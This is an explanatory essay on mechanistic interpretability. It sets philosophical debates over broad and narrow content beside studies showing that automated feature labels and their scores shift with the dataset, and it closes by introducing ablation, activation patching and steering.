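# Internal interventions and world-level feature labels in mechanistic interpretability

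## The question: internal causes named after things in the world

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal workings of neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights, and no programmer writes down the steps the network carries out, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does and then test it. Many of these hypotheses consist of a name for the part, usually taken from something outside the network, such as a dog's head or a famous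 bridge.

In May 2024, Anthropic put a modified version of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours, after turning up the strength of one internal component. When users asked this version how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. One short explanation is that the model recommended the bridge because its Golden Gate Bridge feature was active.

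Part of that explanation concerns the inside of the network. A certain component was strongly active, and its activity made some words more probable. Researchers could say this without mentioning San Francisco. The component has a catalogue number, 34M/31164353, and "the model produced these words because 34M/31164353 was active" describes the same cause and effect. The rest of the explanation is the name, which ties the component to a particular bridge in California. The name may just summarize the texts that go with the component. Or it may attribute a meaning to the component, which the component has only because the bridge exists and those texts are about it. Philosophers have argued over a very similar choice for human minds since the 1970s, and their distinctions apply fairly well to networks.

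### Activations, features and labels

When a network processes an input, each of its artificial neurons computes a number, called its activation. The activations of one layer at one moment form a list of *n* numbers, which researchers treat as a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space. A language model takes in text as tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and computes a separate list for each token at every layer.

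A feature is an internal unit that researchers single out for study. It may be a single neuron, but more often it is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons. Single neurons tend to make poor units because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for images of cats and for images of cars. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that overlap a little.

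A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites the first network's activations, $x$, as a combination of a few features from a large set:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the feature's strength on the current token (zero or more), $b$ is a constant and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, and the second penalty drives most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

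A label is the word or phrase that researchers attach to a feature. The autoencoder's features come out of training as numbered directions without labels. Researchers or a language model then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and write down what those texts have in common.

An internal intervention is a change researchers make to the state of a running network to measure the effect on its output. Steering adds to a feature or amplifies it, as in Anthropic's demonstration. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces a state in one run with the state recorded in another.

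Sharkey and colleagues divide a component's description into what activates the component and what it does downstream. A researcher could describe both parts as relations between strings of tokens and internal numbers, without mentioning the bridge itself.

### Vehicle and content

This has been harder to see because interpretability papers use the word "feature" both for things inside a network and for properties of things in the world. Williams (2024) collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. The same paper also describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features belong to the dog. Williams found that a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues also uses the word both ways,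 mostly for properties in the world but sometimes for directions in activation space.

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space and the content a curve, a dog's head or the Golden Gate Bridge. Only the vehicle has an activation value, which a researcher can set to zero. Anthropic conflated the two when it announced that it had found "millions of concepts that activate when the model reads relevant text", because the vehicles activate when the text is relevant to their content. Here, "feature" refers to the vehicle, "label" to the researchers' words for it, and "content" to what it represents, which is the matter in dispute.

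A feature label seems to be a hypothesis about the feature's content, and it can be wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. They count explanations in terms of features as representational in this sense. They also stress that what fixes a feature's content is an open question, and list as candidates its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other representational vehicles.

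The choice among these candidates affects whether two networks with the same weights can differ in content. They cannot if a feature's connections to other features fix its content, but they can if the things the training texts were about help to fix it. Relations to inputs could fall on either side, because the weights determine which strings of tokens tend to activate a feature, but not who wrote those strings or which bridge the writer meant.

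All of this concerns only content. Some philosophers also place part of the vehicle outside the head, in notebooks or instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* treats this view, called the extended mind, as a separate form of externalism. Even on this view, a direction in activation space is inside the network.

### Twin Earth, broad content and narrow content

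The classic argument that content can depend on surroundings began as an argument about words. In *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, Putnam (1975) asks the reader to imagine Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where the inhabitants even speak English. But the liquid that fills their lakes and quenches their thirst is a compound with a long formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, rather than H₂O. The two liquids are indistinguishable at normal temperatures and pressures.

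The story then moves back to 1750, when no chemist on either planet knew what the liquid there was made of. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, and they are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Both use the word "water", but it is true of H₂O on Earth and of XYZ on Twin Earth, in 1750 as in 1950. The two men are therefore in the same psychological state while their words apply to different liquids. Putnam concludes that a psychological state cannot by itself determine what a word applies to.

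Putnam argues that the word already picked out H₂O before anyone had heard of hydrogen, because a speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Which samples count as the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer. The two Oscars in the example could not really be duplicates, since human bodies are largely water. Putnam's companion case avoids this problem. On this version of Twin Earth, the pots and pans are molybdenum, the inhabitants call that metal "aluminum", and only an expert could tell the difference.

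Other philosophers soon extended the argument from words to thoughts. Oscar₁ believes that water is wet. Oscar₂, who has never come across water, believes something else, although his belief plays the same part in his mental life. Broad content like this depends partly on a system's environment or history, so internal duplicates can differ in it. Narrow content depends only on a system's internal make-up, so internal duplicates must share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* illustrates the contrast with a penny, whose exact duplicates must have the same shape but need not be in the same pocket.

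Narrow content is about the world, just as broad content is. Descartes supposed that all his perceptions and beliefs might be the same in a world quite unlike the one he thought he inhabited. He was treating them as about a world but independent of how that world really was. So a label that names an external object does not, merely by naming it, attribute broad content to the feature.

Some philosophers dispute the verdict on Twin Earth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reports an early objection by Eddy Zemach, who doubted that pointing at the water "around here" in 1750 would have picked out the right liquid and thought Putnam had simply stipulated that it would. Experimental philosophers have also found that people's intuitions about such cases vary. Gabriel Segal, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of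 Philosophy sets out, starts from concepts such as *witch* and *phlogiston*. These refer to nothing in the environment, yet people reason with them, and they help explain what people do. Segal suspects that if explanation works without an environmental contribution in these cases, it may also do so when the kind exists. On a moderate position, ordinary content is often broad, but many beliefs also have narrow content. A feature might likewise have both, and we would then need to find out which one an explanation relies on.

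### Individualism and anti-individualism

That is roughly what the dispute over individualism is about. Individualism is the view that a system's internal make-up fixes the states that a psychological explanation cites, so two internally identical systems would always be in the same psychological states. Anti-individualism is the view that some of those states are what they are partly because of the system's relations to its environment. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Tyler Burge. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that such states depend on the environment constitutively, meaning that they depend on it for being the kinds of state they are. These relations may be causal, as when an animal's ancestors interacted with certain kinds of object, or they may be mediated by other people and their language.

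Jerry Fodor's influential argument for narrow content appeals to causation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their content, and causal powers are internal. For example, an astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon is not thereby stronger than someone who fails to lift the same mass on Earth, because a fair comparison puts both in the same place. Broad content is not internal, so the content that causes behaviour must be narrow. This argument has obvious appeal in a field that relies on interventions, since a researcher who amplifies a feature named after a bridge changes numbers inside a computer without changing the bridge.

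Burge replies that causes can be local even if how we classify them depends on more than local facts. A heart differs in kind from an organ whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could successfully put one in the other's place. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, also rejects Fodor's argument. In Egan's example, a company builds two answering machines with identical wiring. One goes to the singles market and plays "I love you. Please leave a message." The other goes to the Isle of View Hotel and plays "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The recordings sound the same, but linguists would count two different messages because the settings differ. Physicists would count two machines of the same type, and both counts can be right. However, Egan points out that a difference between messages is no evidence of a difference between the internal states that produced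 them, so the example supports anti-individualism less than it might seem to.

Interpretability research fits neither camp neatly. Burge says in the interview that neural explanations by themselves are inherently individualistic, since they show nothing about how neural activity relates to the wider environment, and that this relation is the whole subject of perceptual psychology. He is talking about brains and offers little argument, but there is a clear parallel in interpretability. Researchers use ablation and patching, which resemble the methods of neuroscience, but label features with terms like "Golden Gate Bridge" and "dog's head", which belong to the vocabulary of psychology.

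### Three separate questions

An explanation that cites the Golden Gate Bridge feature therefore raises three questions, and it is easy to answer one of them while believing that one has answered another:

- What evidence does the label rest on: the texts that make the feature active, the effects of interventions, or both?
- Does the feature have broad content? If a network with identical weights had learned from texts about a different bridge, would its feature represent that other bridge?
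- Does the explanation need broad content, or would it work just as well with a narrow content, or with a catalogue number?

Egan denies that accepting Twin Earth and broad content settles whether broad content has a role in psychological explanation. In her view, thought experiments about meaning do not show that scientific psychology has any use for the differences in meaning they reveal. She finds no reason why psychology *must* be individualistic, but thinks it probably will be, given its aims.

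Egan's discussion of an invented example from Fodor suggests how to tell. Fodor defined an "H-particle" as any particle that exists while a certain dime of his is heads up, and a "T-particle" as any particle that exists while it is tails up. He could then convert every particle in the universe by turning over the dime. Fodor thought this classification absurd because it ignores causal powers. Egan argues that things can legitimately be classified by their relations to other things, but that this classification explains nothing that ordinary physics had left unexplained. The broad content of a feature could have the same problem. It might be true that the feature represents the bridge in San Francisco and not some duplicate, without that fact helping to explain why the network produced one string of words instead of another.

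An explanation can also refer to the environment without treating the feature's content as broad. Suppose a user follows the model's advice and ends up at a real toll plaza. Any explanation of this outcome has to mention the actual bridge, but it could combine an internal cause of the model's words with a separate fact about what stands at the mouth of San Francisco Bay. According to Egan, anyone who wants to assign different mental states to Putnam's twins has to make this comparison and argue that those states explain the difference in behaviour better than the difference in surroundings does.

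### Evidence from the environment and dependence on it

A subtler mistake is to infer that an internal state involves the outside world because the evidence used to label it came from there. Suppose someone fills a plain glass tube with coloured alcohol, hangs it outside a window in Oslo, and every morning for a year records the height of the column and the temperature in the local weather report. They then use these records to paint a temperature scale on the glass. All the evidence for the scale came from the weather in Oslo, but a column height of 12 centimetres is a state of the alcohol in the tube, and the weather is no part of that state. An exact copy that had spent the year in a drawer would rise to the same height in the same bath of warm water, and the same scale would fit it.

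Other descriptions of the tube do depend on where it is. "Shows the temperature in Oslo" is true of the tube at the window but not of the copy in a drawer in Bergen. We cannot tell from the calibration which description belongs in an explanation, because that depends on what we are explaining. The temperature of the glass and the expansion of alcohol explain why the column rose, but we also need the tube's location to explain how the owner knew what coat to wear in Oslo.

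The environment can also cause a state without being part of what the state is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives the example of radiation, which can cause cancer although cancer is an internal condition of the body. A mosquito bite, by contrast, has to come from a mosquito. If a surgeon made a mark on the skin that matched one in every internal respect, it would still not be a mosquito bite. Training on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge helped cause the feature named after it, but that does not settle whether the feature's content is more like the cancer or more like the bite.

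A doctor usually recognises a mosquito bite by looking at the skin, without seeing the mosquito, so evidence from the body alone can support a claim about something that depends on the world outside it. Similarly, researchers cannot conclude that a feature's content is narrow just because they confirmed its label entirely by changing numbers inside the network, or that it is broad just because they took the label from texts about a real bridge.

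## Evidence from activating examples: how a feature gets its name

Most feature labels are based on the texts that activate the feature. A typical sparse autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and studies that inspect features by hand tend to cover about a hundred, so language models now do most of the labelling. Usually one language model, the explainer, writes a label and another, the scorer, tests it (Kim, Lee and colleagues, *DECODE*, 2026). Nobody has a list of correct labels to compare the results with.

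### From a corpus to a label

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, describe one such procedure in full. They took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from a corpus, ran them through a language model and recorded the activations of a random sample of features. They counted a feature as active if its highest activation anywhere in the corpus exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.1 for a small model, Pythia-160M, and at 100 for a larger one, Apertus-8B, because the two models' activations are on very different scales. For each active feature, they kept the ten sequences with the highest activations as its activating examples.

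The explainer, a version of Google's Gemini, received the ten sequences and their activation strengths. Its instructions were to describe in one or two sentences the "concept, pattern, or behavior the feature detects", to be specific, to focus on what the examples share, and to say so if the pattern was unclear. These instructions were written on the assumption that the feature detects something.

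If researchers use only the strongest activating examples, they tend to get a precise label that fits only the top of the feature's activation range. Sampling from the whole range can make the label too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a compromise that uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range. The protocol also uses separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels, each with about 500,000 tokens. Two language models from different companies test each other's labels, so neither model is used to test its own.

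### Scoring the label

To score a label, researchers give the scorer the label and some new texts without the activations, then check how well it predicts them. In the oldest test, simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one version. Researchers take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and rescale the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They find the 20 fragments with the highest activations and give five of them to GPT-4, which writes the label. GPT-3.5 then uses the label to predict the activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

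Recent studies also use yes-or-no tests that take less compute. In detection, the scorer decides whether a text contains what the label describes. In fuzzing, researchers mark some of the tokens, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

A scorer can do well on these tests without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on the public website Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The site cuts each activating example to a window of 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which therefore falls on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of cases. The site does not store which tokens were marked in each test, so Chen reconstructed the marks from its code. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were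 given the labels. Chen also cut windows at random places in ordinary web text, which removes this clue. For 49 features, one scorer's predictions then correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. So labels carry information about when a feature is active, but a high score on the stored tests is weak evidence that a label does.

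A label can also score well while fitting many features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features and found that 82.1 percent shared their label with another feature. The label "plural nouns" belonged to 101 features across 18 layers. Detection scores do not reveal this, because the scorer only has to tell a feature's activating texts from random ones, and "plural nouns" may be enough to do that for all 101. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a harder test, which uses texts on which the feature is inactive but a closely related feature is active.

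### The dataset as part of the definition

We can state the procedure more exactly. The label is the description $L$ that best agrees with "the feature's activation exceeds $t$" over texts drawn from a dataset $D$. Let $a(x)$ be the feature's highest activation on a text $x$, and let $L(x)$ be 1 if the description is true of $x$ and 0 if it is not. Using balanced accuracy, which is also Chen's measure, the score of a description is

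$$S_D(L) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[L(x)=1 \mid a(x)>t\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[L(x)=0 \mid a(x)\le t\big]$$

and the label is the description with the highest score:

$$L^*_D = \arg\max_L S_D(L)$$

Both halves are necessary because features are rarely active. Van der Ben and colleagues calculate that an average feature in their Apertus autoencoder is active on about 0.24 percent of tokens. A description that matched no tokens would be right about more than 99 percent of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

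Only the function $a$ comes from the network. Researchers choose the threshold $t$, the dataset $D$ and, in some methods, a list of permitted descriptions. So the label depends partly on their choices.

Suppose a feature is active on texts about red suspension bridges. Corpus A has 1,000 texts. The feature is active on 50 of them, all about the Golden Gate Bridge. Of the other 950, 95 are about other kinds of bridges, such as stone arches. Corpus B is corpus A plus 50 texts about other red suspension bridges, such as the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, and the feature is active on all 50 of the added texts.

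| Description | Score on corpus A | Score on corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Red suspension bridge | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bridge | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On corpus A, "Golden Gate Bridge" and "red suspension bridge" fit the activating texts equally well, because the corpus has no text about any other red suspension bridge. An explainer told to be specific would probably write "Golden Gate Bridge". On corpus B, that description misses half the activating texts, so "red suspension bridge" fits better and the label changes, even though the network's weights are the same.

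In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), Bouchacourt and Brison trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of medical articles and questions. Each embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a whole text. A language model labelled one feature "pandemic impact", but the feature is also active on the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" A likely explanation is that the feature responds to talk of impact in general, and that the examples in the medical corpus that activated it most strongly happened to be about the impact of a pandemic.

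### Which texts occur, and what they are about

Corpus A and corpus B are different samples of text, so switching between them changes only the researchers' evidence. If the owner of the thermometer in Oslo had kept records only in January, the painted scale would have stopped near freezing, but the tube of alcohol would have been the same. In the bridge example, the network's weights, training and surroundings are the same whichever corpus the researchers download. Individualists and anti-individualists would therefore agree that the feature's content has not changed, because nothing that either group thinks content depends on has changed.

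A label can also depend on the outside world by describing what the texts are about. Suppose that every string in corpus A is exactly the same, but its writers lived near a different, identical-looking bridge that they also called the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature would be active on the same 50 texts, since the network receives only tokens. Any description of the strings themselves, such as "contains the words 'Golden Gate'", would get the same score. But "is about the bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay" would now be false of all 50 texts, although it was true of them all in the original case.

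The question of broad content arises only when we use a label to describe what a feature represents. We can then ask whether the feature represents whichever bridge the writers had in mind, and philosophers can sharpen the question by imagining twin networks trained on the two sets of texts. Researchers cannot answer it by scoring labels, because a scorer receives only a label and some strings. The strings are identical in the two cases, so the scores would be too. A high score for "Golden Gate Bridge" is also a high score for "the sort of text that people in our world write about the Golden Gate Bridge", since both descriptions predict the activations equally well, even though only the second mentions an actual relation between the texts and a bridge.

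### Labels for strings and labels for objects

Some labels describe the input itself, such as a string of letters or a pattern of pixels. Others describe what the input is about or shows. Kim and colleagues give two simple examples. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets the label "mathematics", which is what the words are about. A feature active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets a label about typing errors, because the writers misspelled all three words. Kim and colleagues also distinguish two ways an explainer can fail. It can miss a shared surface pattern, such as a common part of a word, or a shared context, such as a topic or tone.

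A feature can easily get an object label when a string label would be better. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, print a sample of labels next to the texts they were based on. One feature was active on the token "papers". Its label mentions academic papers, court documents and printed materials, but its strongest example was a text about abrasive papers, which are used for sanding. Another was active on "Stark" in texts about the town of Starkville, the lighting company Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) refers to what looks like a similar case, since the words "coffee" and "coffins" share their first four letters but have little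 else in common.

Researchers can often separate the two kinds of label by looking for texts that contain only the string or only the object. If a feature is active on "Starkville" but not on texts that call Tony Stark "Iron Man", the string label is better. The same test works for images. A neuron that responds to any dark circle is not a wheel detector, even if most dark circles in a set of street photographs are wheels.

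The question of broad content arises when a feature's label names an object, but not when it names a string. The string "Stark" is the same whoever writes it, and two networks with the same weights will respond to it in the same way. Suppose instead that a feature is active on the name of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and Japanese, on descriptions that never use the name, and on photographs. The feature still responds only to a very large set of inputs, but naming the bridge is by far the shortest way to say what those inputs have in common. That is a good reason to name the feature after the bridge, and both sides can accept it. If the inputs had come from a world with a duplicate bridge, naming the duplicate would have been an equally short way to say what they had in common.

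### The same neuron on different datasets

Even before the first sparse autoencoders for language models, researchers knew that labels can depend on the choice of dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

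Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to have a clear meaning on the Quora questions. The sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the same model, the top Wikipedia sentences were about historical events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940, and the top sentences from the novels described characters who took out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

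To see how common this was, the researchers had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top examples for neurons and in 14 percent of the random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. The annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets of top examples for random directions in BERT's activation space.

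Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to be neighbours, which tend to share a topic or a style. Each of the four datasets also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in each dataset come from different neighbourhoods. Almost any direction would therefore get a convincing label on each dataset, and a different one each time. Annotators also added some error. One found patterns in just over half of the sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

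In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for images. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They labelled its neurons with NetDissect, which compares the parts of an image where a neuron is active with the parts that people have marked as showing, say, a horse, and gives the neuron the label that matches best. They labelled the neurons once using 19,733 images from the ADE20K dataset and once using 10,103 images from the Pascal dataset.

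Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels with the two image collections. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. The other neurons kept the same or a similar label, like neuron 9, which went from "plant" to "potted plant". To check whether a neuron like 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses, the researchers scored such neurons for the label from the other collection, and the score usually fell below the method's normal cut-off. They suspect that the contents of the two collections explain much of the difference. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of those in ADE20K. Because the method can only assign labels for objects marked in the images, it will rarely assign one for an object that hardly occurs.

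The same problem arises when researchers start from a label and look for a matching direction in activation space. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for 32 concepts, once with each collection. Within its own collection, each direction separated images with the concept from images without it reasonably well. But the two directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean identical directions.

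### Labels for networks with random weights

Both studies held the network constant and changed the data. Heap and colleagues instead changed the network while keeping the data the same. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model label and score them in the usual way.

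In the largest model, feature labels for the trained and random versions got overlapping fuzzing scores, even though a network with random weights has learned nothing. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored lower. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated. The scores fell almost to chance.

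The control suggests that a feature can score well just by tracking a single token. In the random networks, each token still enters as the same list of numbers every time, and random weights scramble this information without destroying it. An autoencoder can recover it and produce a feature that is active on "papers" and almost nothing else. Such a feature is easy to label even though the network has learned nothing about paper.

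Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found that training did affect this. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, while features in the random networks tended to stay active on only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels. Object labels are most useful for these features, since no single string would describe what activates them.

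These results count against treating a well-scoring label as proof that a feature represents something. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues define a representation as having a function, and nothing in a random network has one because no training process selected for it. So by their definition, a label can predict a feature's activations very well even if the feature has no content, broad or narrow.

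### Recent tests on autoencoder features

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders partly to find better units than single neurons, so one might hope that an autoencoder's features would keep their labels across datasets. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this in 2026 by labelling and scoring the same features on four corpora: the Pile (the mixture of texts used to train the autoencoders), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub.

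They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that features that score well on one corpus also score well on the others, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score on one corpus is a poor predictor of its scores on the others. They calculated the correlation for four kinds of score on each of two models. Seven of the eight values were below 0.16, and the other, for detection on Apertus, was 0.41. The corpus also determined which features could get a label. Of 300 candidate features in Pythia-160M, 258 had at least one activating example in the Pile and 215 had at least one in Wikipedia.

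Some of this disagreement may be real, since a feature for programming terms should score poorly on an encyclopedia. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text, and even within one corpus. When the researchers made five random draws of ten examples from the hundred strongest, the agreement between simulation scores was slightly below zero. For one feature, the five draws led to almost identical labels, but scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Scores seem to depend so much on the choice of test texts that a low score on a new corpus is poor evidence that the label is wrong there.

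The labels varied less than their scores. Van der Ben and colleagues used an automatic measure to compare how similar the labels' wordings were. For Pythia-160M, deliberate paraphrases of the same label scored 0.94, labels from different corpora scored 0.84, and labels that two different explainers wrote from the same examples scored 0.85. Changing the corpus therefore altered a label about as much as changing the explainer did. The corpus does affect labels, but the average effect is probably much smaller than the change from song titles to wartime dates.

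Bouchacourt and Brison used a more direct test. They had a language model label each feature once, using a collection of clinical texts called CURE, and then reused the labels unchanged. The same model used the labels to predict whether a feature would be active on new texts from CURE and from five other medical collections. Its predictions correlated with actual activity at 0.44 on CURE and at 0.23 to 0.33 on the other five, so the labels kept some predictive value outside CURE, but the correlation was a quarter to a half lower. Five medical experts did much better than the model, and their pooled judgement was right about 27 of 30 passages. However, the 30 features in that test came from the 60 with the highest scores, so they were easy cases.

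### Poor evidence, or nothing to name?

When a feature's label changes with the dataset, the feature may still have a definite content that the labels were poor evidence of. It is also possible that nothing inside the network determines which label is right.

The network's weights determine how active the feature will be on any possible input, so there is a definite set of inputs on which its activation exceeds $t$. A dataset is a sample from all possible inputs, and researchers can correct a poor sample by adding to it. In the bridge example, Corpus B shows that the first label is wrong, and no further text will contradict "red suspension bridge", because that label is true of exactly the inputs that activate the feature.

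But the set of activating inputs may have no short description. If neuron 221 really responds to questions about songs, sentences that begin with dates, and people taking things out of their pockets, then every short label will be wrong about many inputs. Which label is least wrong will depend on how common each kind of input is, which the weights do not determine. Researchers could still make a long list of everything that activates the neuron, but they could not give it a name like "Golden Gate Bridge".

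For single neurons in BERT, this second reading looks right in many cases, because random directions had equally convincing labels and there is no reason to think that a random direction represents anything. But poor sampling caused some of the disagreement. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from each pair of sources and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one source activated the neuron more strongly than any of the ten from the other, so a single threshold for all the sources could have excluded the weaker set and its label. They also found signs of directions that keep the same meaning across sources. For 1.9 percent of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four sources at once. By chance, such a trend would appear in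 1.7 percent of pairs in a single source, and in far fewer pairs in all four.

By contrast, labels for autoencoder features keep much of their wording and some of their predictive power across corpora, and a good deal of the remaining instability comes from the scoring. The label "pandemic impact" looks like a mistake that a better sample would fix. The network has less influence on which features there are to label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with about 131,000 features from the model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Once researchers have picked a direction,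 though, its activations are as definite as a neuron's.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using data that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible practical advice, since people usually want to explain how a network behaves on familiar inputs. One could go further and defend a single correct label by claiming that the training data fix the feature's content, but that is a much stronger claim. It is a form of anti-individualism and needs its own argument. The experiments don't provide one, because they kept each network's history constant while the labels changed.

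Activating examples also show only when a feature is active, not how it affects the model's output. Two features could be active on exactly the same texts about bridges, but one might make "toll" more likely while the other had no effect on the output. They would get the same label and the same score, and researchers could tell them apart only by changing the activations and seeing how the output changed.

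## Evidence from internal interventions: what patching and ablation can distinguish

To find out how a feature affects the output, researchers set one internal state to a chosen value while keeping the weights and input text the same. The network computes everything after that point as usual, and researchers compare the output with that of a normal run.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, use a pond to explain why it is not enough to know what information a state carries. If block letters are thrown into the water, someone with a sensitive enough instrument might work out from the ripples which word they spelled, but nothing in the pond uses the word. Millière and Buckner recommend a test from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

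### Ablation, patching and steering

The three main procedures differ in the value that researchers put in:

| Procedure | New value of the internal state | What researchers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Whether the behaviour breaks |
| Mean ablation | The state's average over a dataset | Whether the behaviour breaks |
| Activation patching | The state from a run on a different input | Whether the output moves towards that of the other run |
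| Steering | The old value plus a multiple of a feature's direction | What the model writes more or less about |

Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that an activation of zero has no special meaning. Zero is therefore not a neutral choice for ablation. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that zero ablation puts a network into states outside its normal range. If the output then gets worse, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the missing information. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset is slightly safer.

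Ablation also gives researchers little control over which information they disturb. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations carry information about the language of the sentence, the landmark and the kind of fact that should come next. Ablating a component can disturb any of these. With patching, researchers can choose which one to change. If they patch in activations from "The Louvre is in", only the landmark differs between the two runs. If they use an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, only the language differs. To study how the model selects the kind of fact, they can patch between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country.

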